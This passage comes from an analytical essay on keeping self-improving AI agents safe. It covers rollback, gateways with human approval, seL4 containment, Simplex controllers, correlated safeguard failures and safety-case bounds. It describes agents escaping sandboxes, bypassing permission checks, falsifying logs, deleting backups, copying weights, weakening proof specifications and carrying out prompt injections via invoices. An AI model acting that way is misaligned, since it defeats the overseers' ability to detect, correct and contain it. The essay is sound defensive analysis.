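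Faster agents need faster detection. If a later version does the same work ten times as fast, it takes 270 harmful actions in nine hours, and 27 of them are irreversible. To keep the total number of harmful actions at 27, the company would have to recover within 54 minutes. Restoration alone takes an hour in this example, so even instant detection would not be enough unless the company paused the agent before starting the restoration. The people who read the logs would not speed up with the agent, so the alarm and the pause have to be automatic.

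In the model, the delay needed depends on how long detection takes. At the original speed, the agent takes 0.3 irreversible harmful actions an hour, or 2.4 in the eight hours before detection. Holding irreversible actions for two hours lets the company cancel the harmful ones from the last two hours, which leaves 1.8. An eight-hour delay would stop all of them, but few companies would accept an agent that sends every email a working day late.

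Undoing the 27 harmful actions is a separate problem. The agent took 5,400 actions in those nine hours, so restoring a nine-hour-old snapshot would also discard the other 5,373, along with anything staff did in the same system.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this loss on a small scale. In one test, an agent edited a file and another person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the other person's work every time. A program that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the conflict for a person to settle. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added afterwards. The database then matched its original state, so a comparison with the original would have shown a successful recovery.

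Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about undo, so the results can't be used to estimate how often rollback destroys later work. They do show that a recovery test must check both that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later work has survived.

### Effects outside the system

Rollback cannot make leaked information secret again. If an agent leaks a password, the company can replace it to prevent further use, but this does not reverse anything an intruder has already done with it. The company doesn't have even this partial remedy if the agent leaks customers' medical histories, because those cannot be replaced.

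Copied weights are worse because the copy can keep causing harm after the company recovers, so the loss model no longer applies. If an agent sends a model's weights to an outside server, restoring the company's own computers does not affect that copy. Whoever controls it can run it without the company's safeguards or train it for another purpose.

Money is often easier to recover. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions and that US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. It proposes similar standard procedures for undoing the actions of agents that malfunction or fall under someone else's control. A bank can reverse a payment because it has authority over the account, but many of an agent's other dealings involve no institution with that kind of authority. Computing time also cannot be recovered once the agent has used it.

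Physical harm cannot be undone, though the company can pay compensation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of an electricity grid run by software that keeps adapting. If a new control policy sets off a chain of failures, restoring the old policy does not stop it, and engineers have to stabilise the grid itself.

Rollback cannot repair such effects, so developers have to prevent them. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the state before every destructive action and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often approval requests would interrupt an agent by replaying 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked it. Their guard requires approval before any action it rates compensable or worse, and once the agent has read data, the guard treats sending anything to an unapproved destination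 as irreversible. It would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. A company could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for irreversible actions, but it would then depend much more on actions being labeled correctly.

### Faults that pass to later versions

A self-improving agent builds each version on earlier ones, so many later versions can contain an old fault. Suppose version 30 introduces a fault and the company discovers it at version 80. If every version from 30 onward contains the fault, the company can find its origin by testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most seven tests for 80 versions. But if the fault shows up in only one run in 1,000, each test needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting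 it, so the search may take about 21,000 runs.

The company can then return to version 29, which discards 51 versions' worth of changes, or remove only the faulty change. Removing only the faulty change keeps more of the progress, but some of the 50 later changes may depend on it, and nobody has tested them without it. Retesting all 50 would take 100,000 paired tests at 2,000 per change, which is near the low end for detecting a gain of two percentage points.

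The fault may also have spread outside the line of versions. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety*, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. Later tasks use the skill, and developers train a new model on records of that work. Deleting the original note removes neither the skill nor what the model has learned. The survey recommends recording the source of every accepted change and everything that depends on it, so developers can isolate and retest the descendants. They also have to keep testing after the repair, because the fault may return as the agent keeps adapting. If the records are incomplete, nobody can be sure that the repair reached every descendant.

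Deleting tainted data is enough before a training run, but a successor already trained on it is especially hard to repair, because deleting the data does not change the weights. *Evolutionary Safety* cites experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not visibly express it. In other experiments, hidden harmful behaviour survived later safety training. Developers therefore cannot rely on reading the data to find the problem, or on further training to remove it. The surest remedy is to retrain from a model saved before it was trained on the tainted data, which may cost as much as the original training and requires knowing which data to leave out.

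Sometimes every saved version has the same flaw. All the versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive used the same frozen language model, so a flaw in that model would be in all of them. *Evolutionary Safety* warns that a newly discovered failure may be older than the version where someone found it, so developers should test a saved version before trusting it. If every version fails, the company has to write a repair, which will have no record of safe use. Until the repair is ready, the company can only restrict the agent or switch it off.

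### What rollback presupposes

Rollback begins only after someone notices the fault. In the loss model, T keeps growing until then, even with a perfect archive. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents used for AI development could compromise the systems that produce new models in ways that are hard to notice and hard to reverse.

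*Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the concern that users may be less watchful if they expect that someone can reverse their agents' mistakes. If better undo tools halve the share of irreversible actions but users take twice as long to notice a fault, the expected number of irreversible harmful actions stays the same.

The person who notices a problem also needs the authority to act on it. If an engineer sees an alarm at midnight but has to wait until 9 a.m. for permission to stop a profitable service, the wait adds nine hours to T. Restoring a shared database affects other teams, and only a bank can reverse a completed bank transfer. A company can settle most of this in advance by deciding who may pause the agent and by practising a full restoration.

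Finally, the agent must not obstruct the recovery. An agent that works against its limits could delete the backups, falsify the logs to hide a fault, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. An agent could also obstruct recovery by accident, for example by deleting old snapshots to free disk space. *Parallax* holds that with state saved in advance, no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. This is true only if the agent cannot reach the saved copies, so the backups, the logs and the control that pauses the agent belong in the protected part.

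### A gateway and human approval of successors

In December 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed controls for AI research in which permission depends partly on how hard an action is to reverse (Ginns, Preston and Murray, *How to govern self-improving AI*, 2026). The AI system would work in a sandbox and could affect the world only through a single gateway, which would be ordinary software, not an AI model. The gateway would allow only operations that people had approved in advance, record every action, and be able to stop the system at any time. Because each action would pass through the gateway, the system could not propose one action and carry out another. A copy of the record would stay outside the company.

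Before a project began, human researchers would sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training process or the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written justification and human approval. Creating a successor or promoting it to wider use would always require human approval. If the safeguards froze a run, only a human member of a review panel outside the company could release it.

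The proposal addresses several weaknesses of rollback. The gateway's record does not depend on the agent's honesty, an automatic stop can shorten T, and the approval rules cover actions that a backup cannot reverse. Successors also need approval before a new model has learned from the data and training code, when faults in either are much easier to correct. But the approver still has to find the fault, and tainted data may look harmless.

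The tiers depend on people judging correctly, before work starts, which actions will be hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's tests suggest this is difficult even for ordinary tools. An action can also become harder to reverse later. Saving the log of a routine experiment is easy to undo until someone uses the log as training data. A company would therefore have to reclassify old material whenever it found a new use for it.

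Ginns and colleagues tested the structure against five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. They report that it stopped three before they took effect. Because they were testing their own proposal on hypothetical cases, this is much weaker evidence than a trial in which outsiders try to defeat a working gateway. The test also cannot show how carefully people would examine each successor if a company produced a new one every week.

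## Whether the measures together bound the risk

No single measure is enough for a self-improving agent. A sandbox can have a flaw, a test can miss a fault, and a backup cannot recall a leaked password. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that any single layer of enforcement is inadequate for agents based on language models, because nobody can list all their possible failures beforehand. The case for doing without a safety proof is that several measures together make up for one another's gaps. This substitution argument has five premises:

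1. The agent can do harm only through the actions open to it.
2. The boundary on those actions holds for this version of the agent and for the next.
3. Faults show up in tests or at an early stage of deployment.
4. People notice the faults and reverse their effects in time.
5. The safeguards do not fail together.

The conclusion is that the chance of severe harm is below a stated bound, such as 1 in 1,000 per year. Since this is a claim about probability, a premise may fail occasionally, as long as the developer can estimate how often.

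### Harm through permitted actions

The premise that an agent can do harm only through its actions is true almost by definition if "actions" covers everything the agent outputs and any work it does badly. But a definition this broad makes the premise less useful, because the outcomes the agent can reach then include whatever people might do with its advice or code. Permission checks would also miss an agent that tests a safety system carelessly and reports that it works, because the agent has done nothing forbidden.

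A developer can reply by narrowing the agent's inputs and outputs until their effects are easy to list. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One read the suppliers' emails and passed information to the others. Alhindi sent it a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account seven times.

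Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program with no language model, which extracted only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. This worked because the team needed only four facts from each email. It would not work for an agent that has to summarise a complaint, or for one that rewrites itself, since a self-modification is a long piece of text that the system then runs.

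### A proved container around an unproved agent

The main objection to the second premise is that the boundary is itself software. It has bugs, and each more capable version of the agent is better at finding them. Alhindi cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its only connection to the outside, a program that fetched software packages for them.

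The strongest reply is to prove the container correct and leave the agent unproved. Such a proof stays valid however the agent rewrites itself, and neither undecidability nor the lack of a world model prevents it.

The best-known candidate for such a container is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. A program on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references to an object, such as a region of memory, together with the right to use it in certain ways. According to seL4's developers, machine-checked proofs establish the following properties, though not for every type of processor and configuration:

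- Functional correctness: the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes.
- Binary correctness: the machine code does what the C code describes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, completed this proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

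Integrity matters most for a self-improving agent. If the configuration gives the agent no way to write to the evaluator, directly or through another program, no later version can alter the evaluator either. Similarly, confidentiality prevents later versions from reading hidden tests if the configuration gives the agent no direct or indirect way to read them.

The developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009, but they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel during the same period. This contrast is better evidence than the absence of defects in the verified code alone, because both kinds of code are in the same kernel and have had the same users.

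### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. The hardware has to work as the model describes. About 340 lines of assembly code (for Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, so some of Lampson's covert channels stay open.

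The hardware assumption can fail. Researchers have shown that on some memory chips a program can change data it has no permission to write by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Such an attack would defeat the container without contradicting the proof.

The developer must still choose the configuration, and the kernel will reliably enforce it even if its permissions are unsafe. In Alhindi's payment team, each agent's permissions looked safe on their own, but an analysis of the whole team showed that text from outsiders could reach agents that saw private data and could change the firm's records. Alhindi could run this check before starting the system because seL4's tools list every capability in advance, and the kernel enforces the same list.

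This works only if the list stays fixed. If an agent writes itself a tool that requires new access, it would need a new configuration, which somebody would have to approve. That lets people control the agent's access, but they may come under pressure to approve changes quickly. seL4 can also grant capabilities while the system is running, but then the analysis would have to account for every change.

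Alhindi also tested whether such a container stops attacks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in data an agent reads, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent could use every function and in 7% when it could use only the functions its task needed. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls to forbidden functions. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks and the unrestricted one 68%, though this difference could be due to chance.

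The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and sometimes failed to carry out the attack. Alhindi therefore also ran a script that made every call the attacker needed. Of the 248 attacks this script could complete with full access, the kernel blocked 181, or 73%. The other 27% are a better guide to what a capable agent could do. They used only functions the task required, such as sending money, but with the attacker as the recipient.

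These results show the effect of restricting permissions, not of the proofs, because Alhindi ran a debugging version of the kernel on an emulated processor, a setup the proofs do not cover. The permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, so they fitted each task more closely than a developer could usually manage.

A verified kernel also would not necessarily have prevented the escape in July. A package-fetching program needs network access, and if a flaw in it lets the agent direct its requests, the agent can use that access without breaking any rule the kernel enforces. A developer who wants a proved boundary therefore has to verify every program that accepts input from the agent and has access the agent lacks.

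### Proofs for the code around the kernel

Until recently, this would have been far too expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a few weeks' work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size. A small, trusted program checked the proofs.

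The theorems cover 239 entry points to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). This helps protect an evaluator, because attackers often take control through memory errors in software that reads untrusted files.

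But the guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and it relies on a mathematical model of how Linux treats them. Most servers use other processors, so they run different machine code. A library can also meet the specification and still give wrong answers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore recommends saying "verified properties" instead of "verified software", and notes that the models of the processor and of Linux need checking too.

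People have to read much less than the whole proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a processor model. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker has to examine only those 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the total.

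Mistakes are most likely to survive in those lines. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programs and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from an AI system that translates mathematics into formal language. Given the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45), the system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the claim became provable.

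Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. This is another case of specification gaming, with a theorem in place of a test score. If the agent inside the container helps write the container's specification, people have to check that specification without relying on the agent.

### The Simplex architecture

Blocking an agent's action is not always safe. If the agent is flying a drone, a container that blocks its next command may cause a crash. The Simplex architecture deals with this by keeping a simple, verified controller ready to take over from a complex, unverified one.

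Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose that engineers have verified a slow program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. The fast program may only rearrange the list. A verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any items.
2. When it finishes, the verified component checks that the items are in order. This is much easier than sorting them.
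3. If the order is wrong, or the program takes longer than promised, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The output is correct whichever fast program the engineers install, so they can replace that program as often as they like. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that engineers originally developed the architecture to test new controllers and update control software during operation. The architecture therefore suits a self-improving agent well.

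For a physical machine, nobody can always tell whether a command is correct, so a monitor checks whether the machine will remain in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves these states. Sha reports that the Boeing 777's main flight controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can handle.

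The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex component do not damage the simple one, and the simple one runs on time and works correctly despite the faults the engineers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system crash can stop both the monitor and the simple controller. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, and tested the arrangement on a pendulum and a small rover. A verified kernel could provide this separation, so the two approaches complement each other.

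Simplex is harder to apply to an agent that writes software or answers email, because engineers have no equations for how a customer reacts to a message as they do for how a pendulum falls. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question. The nearest equivalent of a recoverable state may be one from which a simple restoration program can undo everything since the last backup. A monitor could then let the agent edit files freely but hold outgoing email for approval, because no program can recall an email once it is sent.

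An agent also needs something useful to do after a refusal. *Soteria* (2026) notes that existing monitors offer no verified recovery plan when they block a call. Its system checks a plan against the safety rules before the agent uses any tool, then has the agent follow it. This raised the share of completed tasks by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. However, if the system cannot fully verify a plan, it uses the best partly verified one, so the guarantee is weakest on difficult tasks.

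### Late faults and late repairs

The third premise, that faults show up early, is weakest for rare faults and for agents that behave differently during testing. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, and the result applies only to the version tested. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that testing and verification before use cannot guarantee that a system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated, and recommends Simplex as a complement.

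Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman is more optimistic about detection. In the company's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers*, he writes that there had been essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence that thorough testing can catch misalignment, but a fault that escaped every test might still be unknown. OpenAI has since found that its tests missed a model's habit of working around its sandbox. Better tests might have caught it, so the case does not refute Bowman, but detection depends on the tests a company actually runs.

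The fourth premise fails for irreversible effects, such as a leak of medical records. Rollback therefore contributes nothing to the bound on irreversible harm. That bound depends on the boundary, the tests and the people who give approval. Rollback does reduce the total harm from more ordinary faults, and it leaves staff more time to examine actions they cannot undo.

### Safeguards that fail together

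The fifth premise has the greatest effect on the calculation. Suppose a company has four safeguards, and each fails to stop a dangerous action 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that disables all four. This common-cause failure happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases. The remaining failures coincide so rarely that they hardly change the total. The true risk is therefore about 100 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would not help, but halving the share of failures that come from the common cause would halve the risk.

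It is easy to overlook that several safeguards can fail from the same cause. Containers, a common way to isolate programs, use their host machine's operating system kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that one flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape, so ten containers on the same machine can fail at once. A stolen administrator password may give access to the sandbox, the logs and the backups. If the agent, its reviewer and its monitor are all based on the same model, they may share a blind spot, as in the Infinity Machine, where Claude also helped to write the evaluator.

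The agent's own ability can be a common cause of failure even if the safeguards share no code. Suppose that 99% of versions are ordinary and get past each safeguard about 9.2% of the time, while the other 1% are unusually capable and get past each one 90% of the time. On average, each safeguard still fails in 10% of cases. But an unusually capable version gets past all four with probability 0.9^4, or 66%. The overall chance of a version getting past all four is therefore about 0.7%, or once in 150 cases, and most of that risk comes from the unusually capable versions.

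Testing one safeguard at a time cannot reveal this problem, because in both examples each safeguard would score 90%, the same as if they were independent. A company would have to attack all four together. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 independent attempts without a joint failure to show that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Attempts by today's agents would also provide little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a later version that is better at attacking.

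Safeguards built by different teams with different methods can fail in more varied ways. But Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on an earlier paper by Sha, explains that dividing a fixed budget among diverse components can make a system either more or less reliable. According to Sha, a simple and reliable core that protects the critical functions matters more. That favours a small verified boundary over a large collection of mediocre monitors.

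### The bumpers proposal

Bowman's proposal, named after the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, explicitly relies on several largely independent defences. A developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, then examines it in many ways, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Monitoring after release gives them further chances to catch a problem.

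Bowman considers none of these methods reliable enough alone, but expects that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early system with human-expert abilities. To evade them all, a model would have to hide its intentions from checks of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from tests. Bowman recommends that researchers who know all the defences try to build a harmful model that gets past them. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because many other harmful models are possible.

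Repeating the process weakens it, because each time a developer adjusts the training until a warning disappears, they may select a model that is better at avoiding the warning. Bowman thinks that a full set of excellent defences might withstand thousands of repetitions, while two or three defences could fail after a handful.

A developer that has rejected many models should also have less trust in the next one that passes, even if its defences have not become any weaker. Suppose that the defences miss a misaligned model 1% of the time and never reject a good one. If 20% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a model accepted, and the chance that this model is misaligned is about 0.25%. If 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer needs about 50 attempts on average, and the chance rises to about 50%.

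Bowman acknowledges that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It is meant to make a good outcome likely when time is short, and it does not provide the numerical bound in the substitution argument.

### Three positions

Some developers think engineering measures are enough for present systems. Other industries also operate without complete proofs, and limited access combined with quick repair can keep most failures small. Bowman's proposal supports a version of this view for systems around the level of human experts. But agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into other companies' systems during tests. The record so far is short and comes from a period of rapid change. It supports the view that the measures can prevent a catastrophe, but not that they reliably keep agents within their limits.

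Others argue that only proofs will suffice for much more capable systems. Alhindi reports that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take this view because a limit that has withstood every known attack may still fail against one that a stronger model invents. This is a good argument for verifying the boundary, since a proof covers even attacks that nobody has imagined, as long as they don't violate its assumptions. It is less convincing as a case for relying on proofs alone, because a more capable agent may also be better at exploiting hardware faults and persuading people to act on harmful advice. The boundary can't block all advice if the agent is to give any.

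A third view is that neither proofs nor engineering measures suffice without limits on development. Companies need time to test each version, repair their safeguards and write specifications, and competition may not allow it. Bowman's plan partly supports this view. If making a model safe turns out to be slow and expensive, the plan depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers enough time. Bowman also expects the plan's main assumptions to start failing for systems far better than people at reasoning. Critics reply that limits are hard to define, could be abused and would delay the benefits of AI. They could add that a pause does not by itself make any safeguard work.

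These views are partly compatible because they concern different levels of capability. A company could use engineering measures today, verify its containment boundary before the next large advance, and support limits that give it time to do so. Their proponents disagree about when one approach stops being enough, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when that happens.

### Stating the bound in a safety case

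A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. For a self-improving agent, the case would define severe harm, state the bound on risk and the period it covers, and give evidence for each premise. It would also list its assumptions and the changes that would invalidate it.

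Suppose that an online shop defines severe harm as the disclosure of more than 10,000 customers' records. This can happen if the agent breaks through its boundary, or if a faulty version discloses the records by permitted means. The chance of severe harm in one year is then at most

b + f × t × r

where b is the chance that the agent breaks through the boundary, and f is the chance that the company adopts or tests a version with such a fault. If there is a faulty version, t is the chance that tests and early stages miss it. If they miss it, r is the chance that nobody stops it in time.

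With b = 0.1% and the other three at 10%, the bound is 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500. But a fault that escapes the tests is probably also harder to notice in use. If r is 50% instead of 10%, the bound rises to 0.6%. This is the problem of shared causes again, and the company has to account for it when estimating r, because r covers only cases where the tests have already failed.

A proof about the kernel would support part of the estimate for b, but b also has to include faulty hardware, bad configurations and flaws in the programs that serve the agent. If the company has no good evidence for f, it can assume the worst and set f to 100%, which gives a bound of 1.1% with the original figures. Bowman describes a research programme called AI control that takes a similar approach, building safeguards meant to work even if the model is thoroughly misaligned.

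Doubt about the argument itself can matter more than all these numbers. If the company is only 99% sure that its assumptions are true, and harm could be certain if they are false, the 0.2% bound becomes about 1.2%. Adding more safeguards within the same argument cannot bring the bound below 1%. To do that, the company has to test the assumptions or ask outsiders to look for mistakes in them.

The case also has to cover every version that the acceptance gate might admit during the year. If the company instead shows that each version has at most a 0.2% chance of causing severe harm, and adopts 80 versions, the bound for the whole series could be as high as 16%. The company can avoid this multiplication for the boundary because one proof covers all the versions. It has no comparable proof for tests or human review, so the case would need new evidence whenever a version differs too much from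 those already examined.

Finally, the case would have to match each measure to the failures it addresses:

| Measure | Accidental damage | Specification gaming | Slow drift | Agent working against its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keeps damage inside the sandbox but does not find it | Prevents edits to the evaluator but not use of its faults | Keeps the standard fixed but does not reveal what it omits | Strong while the isolation software, hardware and configuration hold |
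| Least privilege | Limits how far damage spreads | Little help if permitted actions are enough to raise the score | Limits the effects but not the decline | Limits the worst case but leaves harmful uses of permitted actions |
| Tests before adoption | Good for the functions they exercise | Hidden tasks catch overfitting but not faulty scoring rules | Good if they compare each version with the original on the right property | Weak if the agent recognises tests |
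| Staged deployment | Reveals common faults and limits losses from rare ones | Real work can show that a high score was empty | Weak unless the company keeps comparing results over a long period | Limits early losses but may miss behaviour that depends on wider access |
| Reversibility | Good if people notice in time and the effects stay inside the system | Restores an earlier version once people find the trick | Restores lost qualities but may give up later gains | Weak after a leak or if the agent can reach the backups |
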